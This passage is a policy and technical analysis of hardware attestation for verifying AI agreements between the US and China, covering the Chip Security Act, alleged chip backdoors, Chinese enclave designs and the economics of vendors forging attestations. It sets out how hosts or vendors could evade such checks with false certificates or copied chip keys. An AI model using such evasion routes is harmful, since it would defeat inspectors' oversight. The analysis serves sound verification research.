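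Foster's account of the conversation is easy to believe, although nobody else has confirmed it and, as the bill's sponsor, he has an interest in showing that the bill would work. The method already works on the H100, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

### Whether an open check is a backdoor

Supporters of the Act say that a location check differs from a backdoor because it would be public and would give no one access to the chip's data. Nvidia's customers already collect temperature and power data from every GPU, which reveals more about their work than a rough location does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that the vendor would keep the location data and contact the government only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The scale of smuggling also supports their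 case. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

In 2025, Nvidia objected to location checks less because of what they do than because of how foreign customers would see them. Customers who suspect that an American law has put something in the chip may buy from someone else, even if the law requires very little. CSIS, a Washington think tank, likewise asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in American technology. Some critics doubt that tracking would be useful at all. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not show which.

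The Act's supporters are right that a documented function that measures distance is not a backdoor. Their best argument for the Act is that compliance would be easy, because the keys are already in the chips and Nvidia could add the check through a software update. But this makes it harder for Nvidia to reassure Beijing, because Chinese officials can take the same facts as confirmation that Nvidia can, at the US government's request, add a new function to a chip it has already sold.

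### The evidence for a backdoor in the H20

Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The Chinese regulator did not release a firmware sample, a recording of suspicious network traffic or a description of a hidden command. In August 2025, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said a hardware backdoor could let someone shut the chip down remotely, but did not demonstrate one.

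| Function | What it would do | Public evidence that Nvidia's chips have it | Position under the Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Limit how far a chip can be from a known server | Demonstrations on the H100; Nvidia's own software reports location | One of several permitted methods |
| Operating licence | Stop an unlicensed chip from starting or connecting | None | Not required, but Foster plans a separate bill |
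| Kill switch | Let someone turn a chip off remotely | None | Nobody may read the Act as requiring one |
| Hidden access to data | Let someone copy a model or a test | None | Not among the listed requirements |

Chinese companies ran large numbers of H20s, so Chinese engineers had ample opportunity to check them for unexplained outgoing messages. The lack of any published finding is moderate evidence against a backdoor that communicates regularly, but little evidence against one that stays dormant until it receives a signal.

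China's conduct also suggests that the accusation was about more than security. Officials who firmly believed that Nvidia's chips had kill switches would probably not have approved a large batch of H200s six months later. Discouraging purchases also helped Chinese chipmakers and gave Beijing bargaining power. Still, a government could consistently accept the risk for a company's chatbot and reject it for state computers, and a test of another state's AI models would be more sensitive than most government work.

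Nvidia's denial is somewhat credible, because the company would lose customers everywhere if a backdoor were discovered. But not all of its public statements on related matters have held up. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

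### Why a legal mandate matters without a backdoor

American law does not clearly let the government order a chip vendor to sign something or add a function. The Act would partly settle this. If the Commerce Department chose a method that runs on the chip, Nvidia would be legally required to install and maintain software or firmware there for the government's purposes. An intelligence agency that wanted more would then be asking Nvidia to alter an existing function, which is easier to hide than adding a new one.

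The Act covers chips that leave the United States, so it would not affect the server in the running example, but it would affect American GPUs sent to China or a neutral country for a test. Chips in an isolated building could not answer a landmark's signals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to alternatives for such sites, including on-site audits and certification by an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. In a Chinese building, either could mean regular visits by people accountable to the US government, in addition to the inspectors the agreement allows in.

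Rehman notes that the Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and that such records could also help verify a treaty. China would have more reason to accept timed signals if it ran its own landmarks and both states could see the results, but the Act doesn't provide for this.

The hearing on 3 December gave Chinese officials clear statements of where Nvidia's duties lie. Scott told Huang that "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said that Nvidia's responsibility was to "comply fully" with American policy. The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper quoted those words the next day in the headline *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026). Huang had earlier resigned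 amid reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and Nvidia's board reinstated him ten days before the hearing. The board had heard from senior American officials and said their input gave it confidence that his return posed no national security risk.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. The bill would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. If it became law and applied to chips abroad, the licence issuer could stop a test in China by letting a licence expire, without a hidden kill switch.

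## Chinese trusted computing and domestic enclaves

China was building its own trusted hardware long before the dispute over the H20. Chinese buyers can now choose servers whose enclaves depend on Hygon's or Huawei's keys, and Huawei researchers have built an enclave for one of the company's AI chips. China therefore no longer has to rely on Intel, AMD or Nvidia for every enclave it uses. But using any of these products still requires trusting a vendor's key, as it does with the American ones, so American inspectors would have much the same reasons to distrust them.

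### National standards and algorithms

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and records fingerprints of the software the computer loads at startup. An industry body founded by American companies sets the standard, and China long kept foreign versions out. Until 2020, Chinese rules treated all encryption products as state secrets and excluded foreign ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), an American think tank. ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015) lists TPMs among the products that nobody could sell without a certificate from the state regulator.

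These rules protected Chinese companies from competition, but security was a motive too. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) writes that Snowden's 2013 leaks confirmed what many in China already believed about American technology and strengthened an existing push for "secure and controllable" products.

China's counterpart to the TPM is the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which does the same job with Chinese algorithms. The standard, in a translation sold by Code of China, defines three roots of trust: the component that takes the first fingerprint, a master key that protects everything the module stores, and an endorsement key that backs the module's reports. The current interface standard, the National Cryptography Administration's *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), took effect in July 2021. Foreign-style modules are no longer completely absent. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland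 only)* says the built-in TPM is not supported in mainland China, but server customers can plug in either a TCM or a TPM.

A TPM or TCM is passive. The CPU starts first, and the first code it runs sends the module a fingerprint, so malicious code at that stage can send a false one. The Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM), standardized nationally in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 40650-2021* (2021), instead receives power before the CPU, reads the startup firmware, and lets the CPU start only if the firmware matches an approved version. This would catch a host that had altered the firmware on the motherboard, but not a flaw in the CPU's own permanent code, which the module cannot read. Inspectors would also have to trust the module's maker as well as the CPU's.

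Three national algorithms underlie these standards. SM2 is a public-key system based on elliptic curves, used to sign messages, encrypt them, and let two parties agree on a shared key. SM3 is a hash function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, much like SHA-256. SM4 serves the same purpose as the American standard AES, encrypting data in 128-bit blocks with a 128-bit key.

The algorithms are not much of an obstacle to an American inspector. All three are public, international standards include them, and nobody has published a practical way to break them. Common open-source software can check an SM2 signature on a laptop. The difficulty, as with AMD's signatures, is knowing who has the secret key.

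### Hygon's CSV

Hygon's server processors derive from AMD's. In 2016 AMD agreed to license its first Zen design to joint ventures with a Chinese partner for $293 million plus royalties. Two years later Hygon began selling a chip closely related to AMD's server chip. The US government restricted exports to Hygon in June 2019, and AMD did not license its later designs.

Hygon's enclave technology, CSV (China Secure Virtualization), protects a whole virtual machine, as AMD's does. A security processor on the chip manages a separate memory encryption key for each virtual machine. According to Alibaba Cloud, the customer supplies the virtual machine's expected fingerprint, and the security processor blocks the launch if the fingerprint it measures is different.

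OpenAnolis, a Chinese open-source community, describes three generations of CSV. The first encrypts the virtual machine's memory. The second also encrypts the processor's working state, which the host could otherwise read whenever the virtual machine paused. CSV3 adds memory isolation. According to openEuler, a Chinese version of Linux, the hardware blocks reads and writes to that memory from outside. AMD launched its comparable protection, SEV-SNP, in 2021. Hygon had lost access to AMD's new designs by then, so it presumably developed CSV3 itself.

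The AMD ancestry is still visible in the software. In openEuler's *Add HGSC_CERT_IMPORT ioctl interface for Hygon CPUs*, a Hygon engineer's code handles a CSV-specific command and passes the commands CSV shares with SEV to the driver written for AMD.

### From a Hygon report to its root

Suppose American inspectors are testing a Chinese laboratory's model in a Chinese data centre, on a server with a Hygon CPU. This reverses the running example, because China is now the inspected state and the home of both the host and the vendor. The inspectors send a random number, and the server returns a report on the virtual machine. The chip's security processor signs the report, according to openEuler's *Support request attestation report from CSV guest*.

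In Alibaba Cloud's account, the inspectors take only two more steps: they check the signature against the chip's certificate, then check that Hygon signed the certificate. Hygon's code, published on Docs.rs, lists more keys, including a Hygon Root Key, a Hygon Signing Key, a Chip Endorsement Key and a Platform Endorsement Key. Their numeric codes match those in AMD's first version of SEV, where each key in that list certifies the next. If Hygon kept AMD's arrangement, the Platform Endorsement Key signs the report, and the inspectors work back from it to the root key.

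The inspectors would find Hygon's root certificate built into *csv-rs 0.1.0*, Hygon's free software library, with a note that it came from Hygon's own certificate server. They can check every signature in the chain offline. AMD's certificates are just as easy to get, as the IETF page describes. As with AMD, the Americans would still need to know who can use Hygon's root key and whether Hygon keeps copies of its chips' secrets.

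Hygon could also stop a new server from ever running an enclave by withholding the Hygon General Security Certificate, which someone must import into the machine before CSV will work. When Hygon's engineer tried to launch a protected virtual machine without one, the launch failed, but it succeeded after the import. Inspectors would therefore want the certificate installed before they depended on the machine.

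*Insecure Until Proven Updated* showed that outsiders could use outdated firmware to extract the unchanging key of AMD's older chips, and Hygon's chips may have inherited this weakness. American inspectors should find out whether Hygon has since tied its keys to firmware versions, as AMD did. If it hasn't, a host with an old chip might be able to forge reports without Hygon's help.

AMD's first design also let the machine's owner add a second signature to the Platform Endorsement Key's certificate, and Hygon's code still has a key type for the owner and room for two signatures. If Hygon's chips support this, American inspectors could act as the owner, sign each machine's certificate in person, and reject any report not backed by a certificate they signed. Hygon could then not pass off an invented chip as an inspected one. But this would not stop a host that had obtained the chip's fused secret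 from Hygon and used it to recover the platform key.

### Huawei's virtCCA

Huawei's Kunpeng server processors use the instruction set of the British company Arm. Arm's design for protected virtual machines, the Confidential Compute Architecture, needs newer chips. In *virtCCA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) imitated this design on older chips using TrustZone, an Arm feature that divides a processor into a normal world and a secure world. Several of the researchers worked at Huawei, which now offers virtCCA on Kunpeng servers.

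virtCCA runs protected virtual machines in the secure world, and a small monitor program controls their memory and keeps them isolated from each other. On processors with hardware support for this arrangement, virtCCA slowed real workloads by less than 29.7%, even those that moved a lot of data in and out.

When the server starts, code permanently built into the chip takes a fingerprint of the next layer of firmware, and that layer then measures the others, including the monitor. The chip signs these measurements with its Initial Attestation Key. The monitor signs the measurements of the virtual machine with a second key. The chip's signed report contains a fingerprint of that key, so nobody can combine reports from different machines. openEuler's *Attestation Samples* provides public code that a customer can use to check the device certificate, the signatures and the random number.

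According to Xu and colleagues, a certificate authority provides the Initial Attestation Key and its certificate, and both are in place when the chip leaves the factory. Huawei or its manufacturer therefore probably had the secret key at some point. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker who took over the firmware still couldn't forge a report, because the firmware cannot read the key, but that does not protect an inspector from a vendor that has a copy of the key.

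Huawei's *Using a Remote Attestation Demo* shows that the reference values come in the same package as Huawei's startup firmware. The example lists separate fingerprints for six components. This gives inspectors more information than AMD's version numbers do, but Huawei writes both the firmware and the list.

Physical access is a bigger problem for verification. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't physically reach the machine, and exclude attacks such as tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. In the mirror example, the host is a Chinese company that can open the server at any time. Even if American inspectors trusted Huawei completely, virtCCA's design would not assure them that the host could not read their questions.

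Kunpeng chips also support an older kind of enclave under iTrustee, Huawei's operating system for the secure world. Developers need a certificate from Huawei to run a program there, so American inspectors would need Huawei's approval for their test program.

### An enclave inside an Ascend chip

Huawei's accelerators for large AI models are called Ascend. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes an enclave built on the Ascend 910A by changing the chip's firmware, without new hardware. Unlike Nvidia's system, it needs no enclave on the CPU, so users have to trust only the AI chip. Most of the researchers worked at Huawei's research centre in Zurich.

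In the mirror example, the Chinese laboratory and the American evaluators would each agree on a separate secret key with the chip. The host would copy the encrypted weights and questions into the chip's memory. When the host ordered the chip to run the model, the firmware would first remove the host's access to that memory. It would then check the list of operations against codes supplied by the laboratory and the evaluators, because a dishonest host could otherwise insert an operation that copied weights into the answer. The chip would decrypt the weights only after these checks. It would encrypt its output with the evaluators' key before restoring the host's access to the memory.

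The protection slowed a 125-million-parameter model by 0.91% and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by 0.028%. The largest models Dhar and colleagues list have 13 billion parameters, and they note that one chip's memory cannot hold a 70-billion-parameter model. A frontier model would need many chips with protected links between them. The design also gives the evaluators the model's raw output, but in a check between states, the laboratory would probably want to release only an agreed score.

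Huawei would still be the root of trust, because the vendor embeds a key in each chip during manufacture and signs the firmware. The chip derives its other keys from the embedded one. Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud provider will run the certificate system that lets users recognise a genuine chip. In the mirror example, the host could then also cheat by vouching for a chip that does not exist.

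The 910A dates from 2019, and Huawei has since released several newer Ascend chips, so a prototype on the 910A does not show what protection a buyer gets in 2026. Inspectors would need to obtain the attestation documents for the exact chip in the server and test that its enclave works as described.

### Designs that depend less on the vendor

Some Chinese researchers also want to rely less on a single chip company. In *CCxTrust*, Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024) write that depending on one hardware root of trust limits users' confidence in cloud platforms. Their co-authors include Shen and Qin, from the same institute, who broke AMD's Milan chips.

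Penglai, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is an open-source enclave system for RISC-V, an instruction set that any company can use without a licence. A small monitor program controls which memory each enclave can access. Both states could read the design and build their own chips from it, but they would still have to show that a finished chip matched it.

Ant Group developed HyperEnclave, which isolates programs with open-source software on ordinary CPUs and uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to sign attestations. The CNCF (2025), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, calls it fully vendor-agnostic. The attestation is vendor-agnostic, but the CPU still has to run the isolating software correctly, and users have to trust whoever made the TPM.

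The same CNCF article describes a compromise that already runs on Hygon servers. Each server has a physical TPM, and an outside certificate authority, which could be the customer's own, certifies the TPM's key. When a protected virtual machine starts, a virtual TPM inside it creates a new key, which the physical TPM helps certify. The inspectors then receive two reports, one traceable to Hygon's root and the other to the outside authority.

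Two states could choose that authority together, so Hygon would no longer be the only party vouching for the machine. But the virtual TPM's certificate request passes through the host's virtualisation software. If Hygon gave the host a false certificate, the host could run an imitation enclave and might be able to send that enclave's key to the real TPM for certification. Malicious Hygon firmware could also read the virtual TPM's memory. Under this scheme, customers don't have to rely on one company's certificates, but they are still exposed to a CPU vendor that helps the host.

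### Foreign designs and factories

Chinese enclaves still rely on foreign designs and sometimes on foreign parts. Hygon's chips are based on AMD's designs, and Huawei's Kunpeng chips depend on Arm's instruction set. Arm said it would keep supplying Huawei with technology that did not originate in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm China Will Make Chips With ‘State-Approved’ Cryptography*.

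TSMC in Taiwan made Huawei's original Kunpeng 920 and Ascend 910 chips until American export rules stopped it in September 2020. Huawei then turned to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, whose factories use Dutch, Japanese and American machines. But in 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B and found silicon from TSMC, and in 2025 it found TSMC silicon and South Korean memory in samples of the 910C.

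Most designers of advanced chips also use software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. The US government halted sales of such software to China in May 2025 and allowed them again about six weeks later. It is less clear which factory makes Hygon's current processors.

None of these foreign companies holds the Chinese vendors' attestation keys, so they can't forge a Hygon or Huawei certificate. A factory or chip-design software could in principle add a hidden circuit, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt even its domestic chips. AMD's knowledge of the design Hygon started from might help Washington, but that knowledge has become less useful with each generation since 2019.

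### Rules that favour domestic processors

Because of Chinese procurement rules, American inspectors would probably encounter these chips in state facilities. In December 2023 the government published new purchasing standards for computers and servers and a list of 18 processors that had passed a "safe and reliable" review. The list included Hygon and Huawei products but nothing from Intel or AMD. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that the rules directed government agencies above the township level to buy from the list. State-owned companies have separate orders to replace foreign technology by 2027, according to press reports. OpenAnolis says such policies have also created demand for enclaves with a domestically controlled root of trust.

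The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western researchers link to the Ministry of State Security, reviewed the processors. If the centre saw confidential designs, it may know more about the chips' weaknesses than any foreign inspector could. Its approval gives Chinese officials a reason to trust the chips but would give American officials a reason to be cautious.

Private Chinese laboratories can still use foreign hardware when they can get it. A test of a commercial model might therefore run on Nvidia chips, but a test in a new state-funded data centre would probably have to use Chinese ones.

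### What the United States would have to believe

To accept a passing result from a Hygon server with Ascend chips, the American inspectors would have to believe that Hygon and Huawei had certified only genuine chips and had given nobody a copy of those chips' secrets, that the signed firmware did what the companies said, and that the Chinese state did not know of an unrepaired flaw. Chinese evaluators have to believe the same things about Intel and Nvidia in the running example. Better algorithms or chips from another country would not remove any of these assumptions.

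| What the inspectors depend on | American chips | Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| The root key | The vendor controls it | The vendor controls it |
| No copies of chip secrets | AMD can almost certainly recompute them, and Intel has stored some | Huawei's keys are installed at manufacture; Hygon's practice is unclear |
| Evidence about firmware | Version numbers from AMD, measurements from Nvidia | A fingerprint of each component from Huawei |
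| Outside scrutiny | Years of published attacks and analysis | Much less |
| A vendor that can refuse its government | Possible in court, though often in secret | Doubtful, given the broad duty to assist intelligence work |
| Separation of host and vendor | Usually different companies, under one government | Huawei can be both |

Outside scrutiny is probably the most important difference. Anyone can buy an AMD server, and researchers in several countries, including China, have spent years attacking AMD's enclaves and publishing the results. Far fewer people outside China can buy a Hygon server and study it. China's 2021 vulnerability rules also bar researchers from publishing details of a flaw before the vendor has fixed it, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. A short list of known flaws in CSV or virtCCA is therefore weak evidence that they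 are secure.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that national cybersecurity agencies and others have said that independent verification requires open-source firmware and standard attestation protocols. American inspectors could reasonably ask Hygon and Huawei to publish at least as much of their firmware as AMD has. They would also want to compare the published firmware with what is installed on the machines.

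European laboratories have tested some Huawei products. The sec-certs database of security certificates lists a Dutch certificate for the firmware of a Huawei hardware security module, valid until November 2028, and a Spanish one for a Huawei cloud platform, which expired in February 2026. Xu and colleagues cite a document on iTrustee's security claims, hosted by France's cybersecurity agency. These examples show that Huawei will submit products to foreign evaluators. But each certificate covers one version of a product against an agreed list of threats, and neither the Dutch nor the Spanish certificate covers virtCCA or an Ascend enclave.

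Huawei poses a problem that Intel and AMD do not, because in a test on its own cloud it could be the host, the vendor and the owner of the model. It makes CPUs and AI chips, develops its own AI models, and runs a cloud service with another kind of enclave, QingTian, whose attestations lead to a root certificate belonging to Huawei Cloud. Fewer people would also need to know about a fraud inside one company than about one involving several. Google comes closest to Huawei's position among American companies, because it also designs AI chips, runs a cloud and trains models.

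American law would also be an obstacle. Federal agencies generally cannot buy Huawei equipment, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips without permission could break US export rules, because their makers had probably relied on American technology. American inspectors might need a licence from their own government to test those chips.

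## Whether reputation deters a vendor from helping its state cheat

A vendor may have a commercial reason to refuse if its government orders or asks it to cheat. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips around the world, and customers who learned of a forged attestation might buy elsewhere. This extends the incentive argument that Trask and colleagues make for commercial customers.

The argument starts from the claim that a vendor earns most of its money from customers who trust its products. If the vendor helped its government cheat, someone might expose it, and exposure would cost it sales. The vendor will therefore refuse. But this conclusion follows only if the expected loss is big enough. Refusal pays when:

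*p* × *L* > *B* + *S*

Here *p* is the chance of exposure, *L* is what the vendor would lose if exposed, *B* is the reward for helping, and *S* is the penalty for refusing. A vendor that refuses gives up *B* and suffers *S*.

### An illustration from Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which is about $463 billion a year. Assume that exposure would cost it 10% of a year's revenue, or about $46 billion, and that the chance of exposure is 5%. The expected loss is then about $2.3 billion. Nobody has measured either the 10% or the 5%, and the answer changes enormously with them:

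| Chance of exposure | 3% of a year's revenue lost | 10% lost | 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $14 million | $46 million | $139 million |
| 1% | $139 million | $463 million | $1.4 billion |
| 5% | $695 million | $2.3 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 20% | $2.8 billion | $9.3 billion | $28 billion |

These figures overstate the harm to shareholders because they count lost revenue rather than lost profit. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75%, so $46 billion in lost sales would cost it about $35 billion in gross profit, and the expected loss would be $1.7 billion. The harm would be greater if customers stayed away for more than a year.

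### What refusing could cost

The reward for helping is probably small for a company of Nvidia's size. RSA reportedly received $10 million for making Dual EC its default. The penalty for refusing could be much larger, especially if the request comes as a secret order. When Yahoo resisted a surveillance order in 2008, the US government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo gave in, and the public learned about the threat only in 2014.

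Trade rules can do more damage than fines. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use. The episode shows how much one government decision can cost a vendor, although the government was not punishing Nvidia for refusing anything. If Nvidia expected to lose $4.5 billion by refusing to help its government cheat and $46 billion if it helped and was exposed, refusing would pay only if the chance of exposure was above about 10%.

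A government order may also reduce how much business a vendor loses if its cheating is exposed. Customers who learned that the US government had forced Nvidia to cheat would have little reason to switch to AMD, since the government could force AMD too. To avoid that risk, they would have to stop buying from American vendors altogether, which is harder.

### How likely a forgery is to come to light

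A vendor that put malicious firmware on every chip would run a fairly high risk of being caught, because thousands of customers could find it. Issuing a single false certificate for one server would be much safer for the vendor, since few employees would know and no other customer would receive anything unusual.

A vendor that cheats repeatedly is more likely to be caught than one that cheats once. If each forgery independently has a 1% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of 50 is exposed is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Reputation should therefore deter a vendor more from forging results throughout a long agreement than from helping once, when its government badly wants a particular result. The risks may not be fully independent, though, since the host could use one false certificate for many tests.

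Exposure may also come too late to deter the executives who decide whether to help. RSA's payment stayed secret for about nine years. If a company values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, a $46 billion loss nine years away is equivalent to losing about $18 billion today. The executives who agreed to help may also have retired by then.

### Which customers could leave

Nvidia argues that it has a lot to lose. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it warned that backdoors would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

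But most customers buy Nvidia's chips for their speed, and few use enclaves to keep secrets from the US government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* observes that hardware backdoors need not be a concern in most security situations, although they matter a great deal between states. A German carmaker that read about a forged test of an American model might be annoyed, conclude that no spy agency would go to such trouble over cars, and keep buying. More than half of Nvidia's data centre revenue, $60.1 billion of $107.6 billion, came from the largest cloud operators, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The biggest of these are American and are unlikely to boycott Nvidia for helping their own government.

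China, the victim in the running example, has few Nvidia purchases left to cancel. Chinese purchases made up about 2% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, and the company's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter excludes China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Other foreign buyers are a more serious worry for Nvidia. Governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf that are building their own AI data centres might fear that the United States would use the same trick on them.

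Intel, which would have to sign the false certificate in the running example, has more to lose in China. It earned 29% of its 2024 revenue there, although Beijing's push for domestic processors is likely to shrink that share whether Intel cheats or not. Huawei, by contrast, earned about 71% of its 2024 revenue in China and is already largely shut out of the United States, so American inspectors could not threaten it with much loss of American business.

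### Cisco after the Snowden disclosures

Starting in June 2013, Snowden's leaks gave foreign customers a good reason to distrust American technology companies. Those companies' sales since then are the best available evidence of how much exposure costs a vendor.

Cisco, the network equipment maker, seemed to be one of the first companies to lose business over the Snowden leaks. In the quarter that ended in October 2013, its orders fell by 30% in Russia, 25% in Brazil and 18% each in China, India and Mexico, according to Fortune (2013). Two quarters earlier, before the leaks, its orders from emerging countries had been growing by 13%. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* attributed an expected fall of about 10% in Cisco's quarterly revenue to the "Snowden effect".

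Attributing Cisco's decline to the NSA revelations goes too far. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, thought that the NSA was a factor in China but not the major one across emerging markets, and an executive said the effect was not "material", as quoted in Techdirt's *Cisco Admits That Foreigners Afraid Of NSA Revelations May Have Hurt Latest* (2013). Firstpost reported that Cisco's finance chief found political and economic causes hard to separate. Emerging economies were slowing at the time, and some observers suspected that China was retaliating for American restrictions on Huawei. eWeek's *Cisco Continues to Struggle in Emerging Markets* says that customers were also delaying orders until new products came out. Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs blamed Cisco's own problems for two-thirds of its decline and the global economy for the rest.

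The timing also points to other causes. Cisco's orders from Europe rose slightly in that first quarter, even though Europeans were among those most angered by the leaks. The documents about NSA tampering with Cisco's own equipment appeared later, in December 2013 and May 2014. Cisco (2014) reported a 3% fall in revenue, to $47.1 billion, for the year ending in July 2014. Cisco (2015) reported that revenue grew by 4% the following year, after customers had seen the photograph of NSA staff opening a Cisco box.

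Even if the leaks caused the entire 3% fall, Cisco lost about $1.5 billion, or somewhat more if it would otherwise have grown. In the Nvidia illustration, a 3% loss of revenue and a 5% chance of exposure give an expected loss of only about $0.7 billion. However, nobody showed that Cisco had helped the NSA, and customers would probably punish a vendor more severely if it had helped willingly.

Some government customers reacted directly. Business Insider reports that Germany said it would end a contract with the American phone company Verizon. Verizon had given the NSA phone records, and it lost the contract even though a court order had compelled it to hand them over.

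### Forecasts of cloud losses

Analysts expected cloud companies to suffer most, because the leaks described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA collected data from American internet companies. In August 2013, *The Economic Cost of PRISM on the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry*, published by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, predicted that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion by 2016. The higher figure assumed that they would lose a fifth of the foreign market.

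The market research company Forrester soon published a figure of up to $180 billion. Its article *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* assigned at least $100 billion of that to providers outside the United States, on the theory that customers would fear other governments' spying too. Journalists later presented the full $180 billion as a forecast for American cloud companies. The article called the total "probably unrealistic".

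In a 2014 Forrester survey of 1,668 technology decision-makers at foreign companies, 26% said that their company had stopped or reduced spending on American internet services because of security concerns. About a third of those, or about 9% of the whole sample, named fear of intelligence agencies, according to SiliconANGLE's *NSA spying caused 9 percent of foreign firms to dump U.S. clouds* (2015). Henderson (2015), in *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers Not as Bad*, adds that others wanted to support businesses in their own country or had to obey rules against storing data abroad.

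*Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) estimated from this survey that American vendors would lose $47 billion in potential revenue over three years. Most of this was in traditional outsourcing. Cloud services accounted for just over $500 million, about 2% of ITIF's lowest prediction.

ITIF concluded the opposite that June, saying that losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, but it gave no new total (Fortune (2015)). Forrester's estimate deserves more weight because it came from asking customers what they had done, whereas ITIF mostly collected examples of lost sales. ITIF also recognised that some governments were using the leaks to justify protecting their own industries. But Forrester still relied on what companies said about their own motives, and its survey could easily miss customers who would otherwise have started buying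 American services.

After the PRISM leaks, many cloud customers could protect themselves without leaving. In Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact*, more than 90% of those surveyed said the leaks had led to more use of encryption. A customer who encrypts files before uploading them and keeps the keys doesn't have to trust the cloud company. Inspectors can't do this with an enclave, because the chip has to decrypt their questions to run the test. A proven forgery might therefore drive away more of the customers who depend on enclaves than PRISM drove from the cloud.

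ITIF also argued that the leaks had made the whole American technology industry underperform, according to AIwire's *Study* (2015). If so, one vendor's exposure would hurt many others. Nvidia would have no reason to consider Intel's lost sales when deciding whether to help, but the US government might, and the risk of losses across the industry could deter it from asking. Forrester was sceptical in a 2013 article that governments think this way, since they usually put defence ahead of economic development.

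### Share prices

Investors also reacted mildly. *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches* (Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues, 2015) examined 27 news reports about companies linked to NSA or British surveillance, including Cisco and RSA's parent company, EMC. The study compared each share's movement around the report with a prediction based on how the share had moved with the market over the previous 150 trading days.

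The shares did about 0.5% worse than predicted, on average, over the day before the report and the day it appeared. They recovered slightly the next day, and the remaining loss was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the two-day result is uncertain, because several reports appeared on the same day and the companies' shares may have moved together for other reasons. The sample also includes both companies that cooperated and companies that were victims, such as the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. The loss may have been small because investors expected few customers to leave or believed the companies' denials.

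### What happened to Crypto AG, RSA and Juniper

Crypto AG lost some customers to suspicion long before journalists proved who owned it. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992, and his story led to press reports that the machines were rigged. The *Washington Post* reported in 2020, from the CIA's internal history, that Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia cancelled or suspended contracts. Iran started buying again almost immediately. The company soon became unprofitable, partly because the market for specialised cipher machines was shrinking, but American money kept it going. Its owner wanted intelligence more than profit, so lost sales could not deter the company.

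The original company no longer existed when the full story came out in February 2020. A Swedish entrepreneur had bought its name and international business in 2018, and he said he had known nothing about the CIA's involvement. Switzerland suspended the new company's export licence, and the company laid off most of its staff in 2020. So the heaviest commercial penalty in any of these cases fell on a buyer who had not taken part.

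RSA suffered little commercial harm from the reported NSA payment. Several speakers withdrew from its 2014 conference in protest, but attendance set a record, and RSA's revenue continued to grow that year. EMC had bought RSA for about $2.1 billion in 2006, and Dell, which later acquired EMC, sold RSA for about the same amount in 2020. RSA's denial may have helped, and demand for security products was rising quickly enough that revenue could have grown even if some customers left.

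Juniper's revenue grew by about 3% in 2016, the year after it disclosed the unauthorised code in its firewalls. Sales of its security products fell by about a quarter, but they had been falling before the disclosure, and Juniper was already phasing out the affected firewalls. Customers also had reason to see Juniper as a victim, since the press did not report the Pentagon's role in Juniper's choice of Dual EC until 2021. Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought Juniper in 2025 for about $14 billion.

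### When the company does not decide

All these calculations assume that the company's leaders decide whether to help. But a handful of employees could certify a false key without the leaders' knowledge, and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* warns that one malicious employee can be enough to compromise a component. Shareholders bear the $46 billion loss, while an engineer who secretly works for an intelligence agency risks losing a job and perhaps going to prison. Prosecution is unlikely if the agency belongs to the engineer's own government.

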